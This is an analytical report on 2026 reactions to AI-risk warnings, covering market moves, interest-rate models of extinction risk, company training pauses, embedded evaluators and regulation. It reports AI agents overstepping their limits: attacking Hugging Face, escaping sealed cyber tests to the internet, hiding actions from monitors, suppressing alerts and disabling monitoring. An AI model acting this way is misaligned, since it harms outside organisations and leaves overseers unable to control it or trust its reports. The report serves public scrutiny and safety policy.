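Other bad news arrived the same day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from the rest, by subtracting the part of a share's move that they would expect from the wider market's move. A crude version is possible here. When the chip index was down 6%, the S&P 500 was down 0.64%. Even if chip shares normally move twice as much as the market, the market's fall explains only about 1.3 points of the drop, leaving nearly five points for news specific to chips. The slowdown is the obvious candidate for that news, though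 the estimate covers only one morning and the factor of two is a guess.

Many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Max Kettner of the bank HSBC called the fears "overblown", according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" that hid slowing growth. The Nasdaq still rose 0.7% over the week and closed at a record on September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026).

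### The midterm elections and the falls that followed

The US midterm elections had a much larger effect. On November 3, the Democrats won both houses of Congress after many of their candidates had promised to restrain AI and data centres. Two days later the Nasdaq fell more than 5.5%, losing about $2.5 trillion in market value, according to TRT Haber's *ABD seçimleri küresel teknoloji hisselerinde sert düşüşe yol açtı*. Nvidia alone lost more than $400 billion.

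The reported reasons for the fall in technology shares were about business and politics. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States expects to add in 2028. Smaller data-centre companies were already struggling to borrow, and investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. Nam's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* reports that voters had objected mainly to data centres' use of water and electricity. Nam says shares had risen the day after the vote in relief at a clear result, whereas The Korea Times says technology shares had already fallen that day.

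Fear of catastrophe may still have played an indirect part. After the election, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to data-centre construction, citing a threat to humanity's future as well as jobs and the environment. If such fears win votes for candidates who promise strict laws, they lower AI share prices even when no investor fears a catastrophe.

The table compares four days on which AI made market headlines.

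| Date (2026) | Nasdaq at close | Main AI news | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | −0.56% | AI company heads call for a slower pace | Oil, inflation, interest rates |
| November 5 | More than −5.5% | Limits on data centres look likelier after the elections | Financing, doubts about returns |
| December 3 | +0.3% | AI threatens current encryption | Weak forecast from Salesforce |
| December 4 | −2.36% | Nvidia delays a financial filing; OpenAI falls behind its revenue targets | Weak jobs data |

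The December 4 figure is from The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The election result moved the Nasdaq about ten times as much as the warnings from the heads of the leading AI companies did, and the combination of a late filing and disappointing sales moved it about four times as much as the warnings. The index lost 3.8% in November, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). The Business Times attributes the month's steep fall in AI shares to the elections, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and worries about circular financing, in which suppliers invest in customers who use the money to buy the suppliers' products.

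We can't tell from any of this whether investors believe the warnings. The two-share example suggests that AI shares would hardly fall relative to the rest if 10% of investors came to expect extinction, or if all of them came to see a 10% chance of it. A better way to find out what investors believe about extinction is to look at a price that expecting it should affect.

### The interest-rate test

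A person who may not live to retire has less reason to save for it. If many people saved less for this reason, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking for this effect in real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting expected inflation. In their simplest model,

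*real rate ≈ impatience + yearly extinction risk + growth of consumption ÷ σ*

where σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. Growth appears in the formula because people who expect to be richer later want to spend some of that money now. With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 1% and a σ of 1, the real rate is 2%. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1.05% a year, so it would raise the rate to roughly 3%. If AI made the economy grow by 30% a year and posed no danger, the rate would be 31%.

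Real interest rates rise whether investors are hopeful or fearful about powerful AI. A high rate would therefore not show which they were, but a low rate would be evidence that they were neither. In an online post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either such AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

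Their evidence is mainly about the growth term. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, because these show real rates without requiring an inflation forecast. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than it appears. In surveys of professional forecasters in up to 89 countries, higher expected growth also went with higher real rates. There is no past case of markets pricing in extinction, so for the effect of extinction risk they rely on theory and on earlier research into how the risk of death affects saving.

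Interest rates have risen a good deal since 2023, but the increase is weak evidence about AI. Xinhua put the yield on 30-year US government bonds at 5.38% on September 14, 2026, and attributed the rise to fear of inflation. This is a nominal rate, so it includes expected inflation. If investors expected 2.5% inflation, the real rate was about 2.9%, and if they expected 3.5%, it was about 1.9%. That difference of one percentage point is as large as the whole effect that a 10% extinction risk over a decade would have on the real rate.

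Changes over a few months are a little more informative. If investors had gone from ignoring extinction to giving it a 10% chance by 2036, the ten-year rate should have risen by about a point. It touched 5% on September 14 and closed at 5.053% on December 1, when Newsit attributed the latest rise to strong economic data. Unless expected inflation fell sharply at the same time, investors did not adopt Hubinger's forecast that autumn. The 30-year rate is a less sensitive test, because the same 10% risk would add only about 0.35 points to it if all the danger fell in the first ten years.

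### Why a low rate may prove little

AI could lower interest rates even if it made the economy grow much faster. People save more when they are unsure of their future income, and AI might make some people rich and leave others without work. In a version of Chow and colleagues' formula that includes uncertainty, the interest rate falls by half the variance of growth when σ is 1. A standard deviation of 14 percentage points in growth would lower the rate by about one point, enough to offset the increase from a 10% risk of extinction over ten years.

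Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models that give opposite results for how AI affects interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because wealth will then bring strategic advantages, and this could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. His newer model, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Economists therefore can't tell from a low interest rate whether investors expect little from AI or expect it to be very disruptive.

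The growth term has another weakness. An earlier Marginal Revolution post, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings entirely new goods, such as a cure for ageing, people may want to save for them rather than spend now. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could remove the effect of growth on interest rates. The possibility of extinction would still affect rates, since nobody would be left to buy the new goods.

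It is also hard to profit from correctly predicting a catastrophe. Suppose someone borrows $100,000 for ten years at a real interest rate of 2.5%. She will owe $128,000, but if there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then, her expected repayment is about $115,000. The loan benefits her only if she wants to spend the money now, and a 90% chance of owing $128,000 is a strong reason not to spend it. A professional trader could instead bet that bond prices will fall, but he profits only if other investors come to share his fears before the catastrophe. Because few people are able or willing to make such trades, the market rate may reflect the beliefs of investors who have never considered the risk.

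Investors can also be slow to react to a danger that does affect profits. The S&P 500 reached a record on February 19, 2020, after Covid-19 had shut down Wuhan and begun spreading abroad. It then lost about a third of its value in under five weeks.

One event study found that long-term US bond yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, fell on average around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In Chow and colleagues' simplest model, this would mean that each impressive new system made investors think both explosive growth and extinction were less likely. That would be a strange reaction, so the result may be evidence against the model as much as against the forecasts.

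### What a society should accept

A society that weighs the gains from AI against the danger has to count lives as well as profits. Stanford economist Charles Jones presented two models of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) and in a lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton series. In the first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger.

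Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

*value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < yearly growth ÷ yearly risk*

With Jones's numbers, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at about 6, because Americans value a year of life at roughly six times their annual consumption. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose, and the society should stop when it reaches 10.

Even with the same assumptions about AI, how long the society keeps using it depends on how much people enjoy extra wealth. Under logarithmic utility (a risk-aversion parameter of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The society then uses AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and there is a 33% chance that everyone dies. With a parameter of 2, the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, and well-being approaches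 an upper limit. The society then stops after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side drops to 5, and even the society with logarithmic utility should never start. Hubinger's estimate works out to slightly more than the 1% a year that Jones assumed. The answer also depends on how well people would live without AI, because Jones's simple model has no source of growth other than AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds growth from other sources, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

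In Jones's second model, AI can save lives through better medicine, which makes people willing to accept much more danger. Extra wealth may bring little satisfaction to someone already rich, but extra years of life are worth about as much as the years that extinction would take away. For example, someone who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about how long she lives would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death from a treatment that would otherwise give her 80 more years. Someone who also cares about her grandchildren would accept less risk from AI, because extinction would take away their lives too.

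All these calculations assume that society can stop whenever it likes and that everybody shares the gains. Neither assumption is true of companies in a race, so even the version of Jones's model in which a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable doesn't justify a company taking the same chance on everybody's behalf.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society can also keep developing AI and pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers will spend to save a life. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual U.S. GDP per person. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, spending about 5% of national income every year to reduce it could be justified.

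This figure depends on how much of the risk the spending removes. If it removed only a tenth, it would be worth $10,000 per person, or about 0.5% of national income a year for 20 years. Jones therefore builds a fuller model that varies how effective the spending is. For most of the combinations of assumptions he tries, spending at least 1% of national income a year is worthwhile, even when he places no value on future generations. In an economy of about $30 trillion, 1% is $300 billion a year.

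Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. But Americans accepted that cost when people were already dying, and it may be harder to persuade them to pay to reduce a danger that experts have only predicted.

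*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds, as Jones does, that the level of risk worth accepting is extremely sensitive to how risk-averse people are. But it concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety even with logarithmic utility, the assumption under which Jones's first society accepts a 33% chance of extinction. The case for spending more on safety therefore depends less on risk aversion than the case for stopping AI does.

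## What developers and governments did about the warnings

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work over safety or security concerns. No law required this, and none waited for a rival to do the same. But the delays were short or partial, and the companies continued to release new flagship models during those months.

### Pauses and delays

The table lists the main acts by the date they became public. All of them were unilateral.

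| Date (2026) | Act | Trigger | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI pauses training | Hugging Face attack; signs that its next model was a critical cyber risk | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest planned run held until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic halts some tests and training | Followed its models' break-ins during cyber tests | External cyber evaluations, higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
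| September 15 | Meta reveals the delay of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | One release | Unclear |
| September 25 | OpenAI pauses again | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 28 | Press reports that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | One release, planned for October | GPT-6.2 came out in November |
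| November 30 | Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next flagship | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to its models' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let each type of work resume once it looked safe. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Smaller training runs and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

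OpenAI says these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. It does say that automated monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes. This may matter more in the long run than the two-week pause, because it applies to every later training run that uses tools.

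The second pause began on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it restarted training.

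Outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs were sufficient. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

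Anthropic's Claude models also reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cyber tests and got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company described how it had halted external cyber evaluations.

Anthropic's November delay was different because it did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei says this is because it now requires stronger evidence of alignment and security than it had in November. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 others are moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on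 superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

The six-week delay can't have cost Anthropic much more than $5.4 billion in idle chips. This estimate assumes that two-thirds of its computing capacity sat unused, and otherwise uses the earlier assumptions for a six-month pause. The true cost was probably far lower because research continued. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although a broker also began recommending them that day and the company joined an MSCI stock index, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article.

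### What went on at the same time

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Astra's hacking skills had helped cause the August pause, though the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

These releases don't prove that the pauses had no effect, because both models were already far along and a pause in training mostly delays models that come out months later. A better objection is that the pauses were small compared with the acceleration they were meant to offset. If AI has doubled the speed of a developer's progress, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a developer that stops all work for six weeks of the year still makes 92 weeks' worth of progress at its old speed in the other 46.

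The companies did not slow down together either. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down behind the safety car, but acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI replied within hours with a proposal rather than a delay of its own.

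### Embedded evaluators

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12. Such an endorsement commits a company to very little. The promise to admit outside evaluators is easier to check, and two companies have since acted on it.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an independent examiner. This was an odd choice because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this sort of commercial tie.

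The arrangement with METR is much closer to what Amodei had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six people have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains.

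In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

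The terms are narrower than Anthropic's, as a comparison of the METR and Apollo teams shows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, except on a few topics such as customer data and model architecture | Freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Publishing | No company veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
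| Using what staff say | No special restriction announced | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's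 pledge.

Access to staff matters because a company's documents may omit its employees' concerns. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who saw the dismissals may be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

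The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give Apollo one useful protection. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least learn which questions it could not answer.

Mark Zuckerberg revealed that Meta had delayed its own model but implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagrees with Amodei and Altman's call for the industry to slow down.

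### How rules could change the incentives

A company that voluntarily takes precautions risks falling behind rivals that don't. A rule can help by making rapid development less profitable, by making precautions equally expensive for every company, or by giving each company a reason to trust that the others will comply.

Mandatory audits, the approach of Illinois's SB 315, work mainly in the last two ways. If every frontier developer has to pay for an audit and wait for the result, none falls behind the others by doing so. Rivals also learn whether the others keep their promises, if the auditors are allowed to publish enough. But an auditor who depends on the company for money or access has a reason to be lenient. CNBC's article quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay. A levy on all developers, distributed to the auditors by a public body, would reduce that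 incentive.

Audits also determine how well fines work. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*chance of being caught × fine > profit from breaking the rule*

The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Such a developer might skip a required safety check to release a model a month early. If this kept its run rate $10 billion higher for a year (Anthropic's rose by that much in October alone), and a fifth of the extra revenue was profit, the company would gain $2 billion. That is more than the maximum fine, so the fine would not deter the company even if regulators were certain to find out. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion if the chance of being caught were 50%, and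 $20 billion if it were 10%.

Fines deter companies more easily when there is less to gain from an early release, and they also damage a company's reputation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission go further by requiring a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. That would take away the revenue from the early release, while a fine would take only a small part of it. But withdrawing a model from the market can't undo harm from one that the company uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

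Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He alleges that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards are a public nuisance and that its safety promises deceived the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

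The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if each of the 80 incidents were one violation, but $2.5 billion if the court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them as a violation.

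The other remedies he wants could change OpenAI's behaviour more. He is asking the court to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Confiscating the profits would directly remove the reward for speed. A court can also do this after a near miss, while the company still exists and can pay, which avoids some of the weakness of lawsuits that follow a catastrophe.

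Lawsuits can punish openness. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He would have had less evidence against a developer that disclosed less. A law requiring every company to report serious incidents, as Amodei proposes, would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. An exemption from competition law would let AI companies agree to one. That could be enough if each company would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same. If each would rather cheat while the others held back, they could sign an agreement, but none would keep it. A law that imposes the same limits on every company avoids the problems of competition law and of cheating on an agreement, and it does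 not require the companies' consent.

Amodei has suggested limits of this kind. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a markedly stronger model to improve its successors. For the first 14 days after training, it could not use the model for any capability research. UA.News reports that he compares the limits to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait hardly matters while progress is slow, but it limits how fast AI can accelerate its own development. With a 60-day wait, at most six generations of models a year could build on one another, however fast AI did the research. The rule wouldn't limit how much better each generation was, and a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "markedly stronger" model.

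OpenAI's November proposal has a similar measurement problem. Altman and Brockman want an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards work before moving up a level. They suggest measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which shows how uncertain it is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes it a poor basis for a common limit. The proposal also leaves open what governments should do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

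International verification would address the fear that other countries will race ahead. Inspectors could count chips and check large data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose. But some caution is possible without verification. Anthropic puts its lead over the big Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*). Even if the six-week delay stopped all its progress, Anthropic would lose only an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Several such delays would be harder to justify without some assurance about China.

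### The White House accord, Trump and China

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments.

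| Mechanism | White House accord | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits | Outside auditors, but voluntary | None |
| Fines | None | None |
| Liability | No new liability | None |
| Permission to coordinate | Can't change competition law | Concerns governments, not companies |
| International verification | None | Talks and an incident channel, which could prepare the way |

The accord has had at least some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its four assessments to the accord. But the accord also gave OpenAI a lower standard to meet, because an agreement to work with outside auditors is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement mentions the accord but not Altman's pledge.

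The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, but regulators might still be able to take legal action against a company that breaks it. California is already arguing that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, and signing the accord at the White House was also a public assurance. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of the whole industry.

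Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and has refused to slow AI development. New federal limits are therefore unlikely while he is in office, unless Congress can overcome his opposition. His position also restricts what the dialogue with China can achieve. The two governments can warn each other about accidents, which would be valuable in a crisis, but there would be no slowdown for inspectors to verify while Trump opposes one.

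His refusal leaves much of the regulation to states and to Europe, and the companies are trying to influence those rules too. In October a draft federal bill that Anthropic was promoting became public, and critics objected to it. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says states should remain free to set stricter rules.

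### Why the companies paused

If a company paused because it believed the warnings, it would behave differently from one that paused to repair a fault or to reassure regulators and customers.

If an incident caused a pause, the pause should begin soon after it, cover the systems involved and end once engineers have fixed the problem. OpenAI's September pause fits this pattern closely. It began on the day of the breach and ended 11 days later, after repairs to the same research environments. Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations looks similar. OpenAI's August pause fits less well, because the company was also reacting to what Astra might be able to do.

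Belief in the warnings should lead a company to stop before anything has gone wrong, and to resume only when it has evidence about the danger itself. Anthropic's November delay is the best example so far. OpenAI also put its largest run on hold to get more evidence of alignment, but it found that evidence satisfactory ten days after announcing the hold.

A company worried about regulators or customers would be expected to act when those groups are paying attention, and to publicise its caution more than its return to normal. OpenAI announced the September pause within five days but took 22 days to announce that it was over. This fits the pattern, though the company may have waited so that others could first repair the software flaws it had found. The shelving of GPT-6.1 also has a commercial explanation, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

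Anthropic could likewise have meant its delay for regulators. Amodei announced it four weeks after the Democrats won Congress and two weeks after California sued OpenAI, and he asked for federal law in the same essay. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and that the probability of a company announcing such a delay without an incident is 30% if it believed the warnings, 20% if it feared regulators or customers, and 2% if it only ever reacted to incidents. After the announcement, there would be a 58% chance that Anthropic believed the warnings, a 38% chance that it feared regulators or customers, and a 4% chance that it reacts only to incidents. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why the absence of an incident is much stronger evidence against the third explanation than it is for choosing between the first two.

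There may also have been a financial motive. UA.News cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slower pace suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, investors may welcome a delay for the same reason they favored Microsoft and Alphabet on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these motives:

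- Internal records from the time of each decision. California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand some over, and METR's team at Anthropic may be able to ask the people involved.
- The response to incidents that nobody outside knows about. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If it stopped work only after the cases that reached the press, fear of the public would be the better explanation.
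- Restraint that customers can't see. A company that believes the warnings about recursive self-improvement should limit its own use of its newest model, even before the law requires it.

Anthropic's planned restart in January will be another test. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by then. Analysts think a longer delay could affect revenue in the second half of 2027, so an extension would cost shareholders more than the first six weeks did. If Anthropic restarts on time, outsiders will need METR's account of the safety work to judge whether the company was ready.
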